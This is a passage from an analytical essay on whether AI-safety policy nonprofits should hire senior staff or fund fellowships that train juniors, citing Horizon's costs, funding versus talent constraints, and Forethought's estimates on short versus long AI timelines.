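The money for a senior salary could instead fund a programme that trains juniors and places them elsewhere. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, places people with technical expertise in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Past fellows have gone to the Commerce Department, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment.

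Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile on a site that compiles grants and tax filings, lists the fellowship's pay as $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, with $15,000 towards health care. A full fellow's package comes to at least $128,000, slightly more than the $125,000 assumed for J, before counting the cost of training and support. If Horizon pays the fellow, the host think tank pays for little more than a desk and some supervision. It can then spend its own money on a senior person and host fellows as its juniors, so it hardly has to choose between one senior person and 2.8 juniors.

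Horizon's cost for each person it moves into policy is harder to work out. Its expenses were about $4.2 million and $5.2 million in what appear to be its 2023 and 2024 tax years. According to Horizon's review of 2025, quoted in Longterm Wiki's entry *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, its programmes had helped over 150 early- and mid-career people move into emerging technology policy in three years. If Horizon spent as much in 2025 as in 2024, the three years cost about $14.7 million, or a little under $100,000 per person. One senior hire kept for three years at $350,000 a year would cost as much as ten or eleven such moves.

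That average probably understates the cost of a full fellowship, since the 150 people came through all of Horizon's programmes, and some of those may be short and cheap. Also, not all 150 needed Horizon. Someone with a doctorate in biology who wanted to work in the Senate might have got there a year later without help, in which case Horizon only sped up the move by a year. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) includes Horizon's claim that over 90 percent of alumni moved to full-time policy or government jobs. That figure doesn't show how many of them needed Horizon, because there is no comparison with similar people who didn't get a place. It also covers emerging technology in general, so it includes people who never work on severe AI risk.

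GovAI and IAPS run shorter fellowships aimed more directly at AI policy, but neither appears to publish what a fellow costs. Selecting fellows is part of the expense. At the reviewing speeds described earlier, a first reading of the 18,000 applications GovAI received in 2025 would take between 150 and 1,500 hours, the upper figure being most of one person's working year.

According to Longterm Wiki's *ERA*, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $2.34 million to ERA, a British organisation that runs similar programmes, for two fellowship programmes on risks from advanced AI and a conference on technical AI governance. If each programme took 30 people, a number chosen only for illustration, and the conference cost nothing, that would be about $39,000 a fellow. The fellows finish with some training and a few months of research, and an employer still has to hire and supervise them.

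Zurek's best guess is that governance fellowships produce graduates in the mid-hundreds every year. If 300 of them joined policy nonprofits, and each manager could supervise six, the nonprofits would need 50 more managers. Many graduates go to government offices, which have their own managers, so the real number is smaller. But the programmes seem to be growing faster than the supply of people able to supervise their graduates, which raises the value of an additional senior hire and lowers that of an additional fellowship.

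### Whether money is still the limit

The formula treats money as the scarce resource, but the 2018 respondents said hiring held their organisations back more than funding did, rating the two constraints 2.8 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4. The year before, they thought that doubling their funding would let them do 36 percent more good on average, and that doubling their pool of talent would let them do 48 percent more.

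Since then the field has become much richer. The OpenAI Foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, the start of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience". Policy nonprofits probably won't get much of it, because the $1 billion also covers the life sciences, jobs and community programmes, and AI resilience includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and children's use of AI. The foundation's model safety programme is for technical work.

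Shares in AI companies are another source of money, because many people who worry about AI risk work at those companies or invested in them early. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which it calls a rough research note, the nonprofit Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the AI safety community will be fairly rich from these investments and won't manage to spend most of the money in time. If progress is slower, Forethought thinks an "AI winter" could cause the companies' valuations to crash. A nonprofit that pays a senior salary from donated shares would then lose that income just as companies stopped hiring policy staff, though the hiring stop might also make such staff easier to recruit.

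Some groups that train people have unspent money. Tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Horizon spent about $9.7 million over what seem to be the same three years. If those records are complete, it had more than $20 million left, enough for nearly four years at its 2024 rate of spending. That looks like a sensible reserve for an organisation that promises people two-year placements, but it suggests that a lack of money didn't limit the number of fellows.

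Money was certainly the limit for CAIP, and 501(c)(4) groups still have few large donors. In 2024 the organisations in Rethink Priorities' survey said they could use another $86 million in a year before the value of each extra dollar fell by half. They also rated leadership and policy expertise as scarce. So even in a field with plenty of money, organisations whose legal form, politics or lack of contacts puts donors off can be unable to afford a senior salary, while the others are limited by a shortage of people.

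Some people also doubt that talent is scarce. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* suggests that an employer who advertised now would receive many applications within hours, and should try all their personal contacts before opening a hiring round. This is one person's impression of the movement as a whole, and it fits the evidence on junior posts better than the evidence on searches for heads of policy.

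Suppose a nonprofit has enough money but can add only one person this year because its managers can't absorb more. It must then choose between one senior person and one junior, so S/J drops out of the formula. The threshold falls to 0.4 over three years and 0.6 over ten, so the nonprofit should hire the senior person even if they prove somewhat less useful than expected. Paying an extra $110,000, or even the colleagues' raises, would hardly matter.

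The main constraint then is senior people's time, starting with that of the senior staff a nonprofit already has. If supervising a junior takes a tenth of a senior person's time, it uses 0.3 senior years over three years. The junior provides about one productive year on average in that time, allowing for the chance that they leave. Supervising juniors is therefore worthwhile over three years only if a senior year is worth less than about 3.5 junior years. Over ten years, the threshold is about six. The four-to-five ratio from the 2024 survey lies between these thresholds, although it compares whole hires, not productive years. Taken literally, it implies that training juniors is worthwhile over ten years but not over three. This is too sharp a contrast, because juniors need less supervision as they learn and none after they leave.

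The gain from a hire also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Imagine an official at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre whose work there is worth three junior years annually, and who would produce four at a nonprofit. The move adds only one junior year annually, which is below even the three-year threshold of 1.2. The loss to government would be smaller if the department quickly found a replacement nearly as good, but the 2025 cuts make that less likely. Someone who has already left government and would otherwise join a consultancy gives up little work that matters for AI risk, so almost all of the four junior years count as a gain. This is a strong argument for recruiting former officials and a weaker one for persuading serving officials to resign. The same reasoning applies to junior hires, because a bright graduate might otherwise have taken a job on a congressional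 committee.

Nonprofits have little reason to consider this loss unless a donor asks them to, because the agency bears it while the nonprofit gets the whole benefit of the hire. A donor who funds several organisations and cares what happens in government is in a better position to ask what a candidate would do if not hired.

### Short timelines and the choice of horizon

Much of the case for senior hires depends on a short horizon. People who expect advanced AI soon often argue that donors should plan for short timelines even if they think longer ones are equally likely, because fewer people are working on the short case and the danger is greater. Forethought disputes this. It defines leverage as the good someone can expect to do if a given scenario happens, and compares leverage across scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

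Forethought estimates that if AI systems don't seize control, the future will be 30 to 50 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a faster transition makes it easier for a few people to seize extreme power. Cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 one. These estimates come from the group's own judgement of very uncertain questions, and it says it isn't confident in its methods.

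Its conclusion depends on what a person has to offer. Researchers and policymakers who already know the subject and can start work at once should plausibly focus on short timelines. The 2035 scenario looks better for funders because it leaves time to start organisations, train people and spend large sums well. Efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups that rely on AI, have the most leverage if the transition is more than ten years away. Forethought does not say which scenario is more likely. But a donor who is nearly certain of the 2027 scenario should still plan for it.

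For a nonprofit, this supports hiring seniors and juniors for different reasons. Forethought would probably want a former National Security Council official to work on the short scenario if they already understood AI risk, but not if they were new to the subject, at least for the first few months. The donor who pays for these hires, though, may get more from training programmes whose graduates will be ready in the 2030s. Forethought puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10 to 25 percent a year. If that continued for nine more years, the community would be two to seven times its present size, and somebody would have to hire and train the newcomers.

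The formula can also account for uncertainty about timelines. If a donor thinks horizons of three and ten years are equally likely, adding up the expected productive years on each side gives a threshold of about 1.6. If the donor also thinks each year of work in the three-year case matters five times as much, the threshold falls to about 1.4. Both figures are above the 1.2 for a donor who plans only for three years, because the ten-year case contains many more years of work.

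AI may change the value of juniors before any of these dates. Zurek reports that recent progress in AI is shifting demand in technical research towards more senior people, and that the need for juniors there will probably fall. AI systems can also do some junior policy work cheaply, such as summarising bills or drafting a first response to an agency. If they take over much of it, juniors who only do those tasks will be worth less, while those who can check the results and take them to a congressional office may be worth more. Juniors would then have fewer skills to learn, but the remaining ones take the longest.
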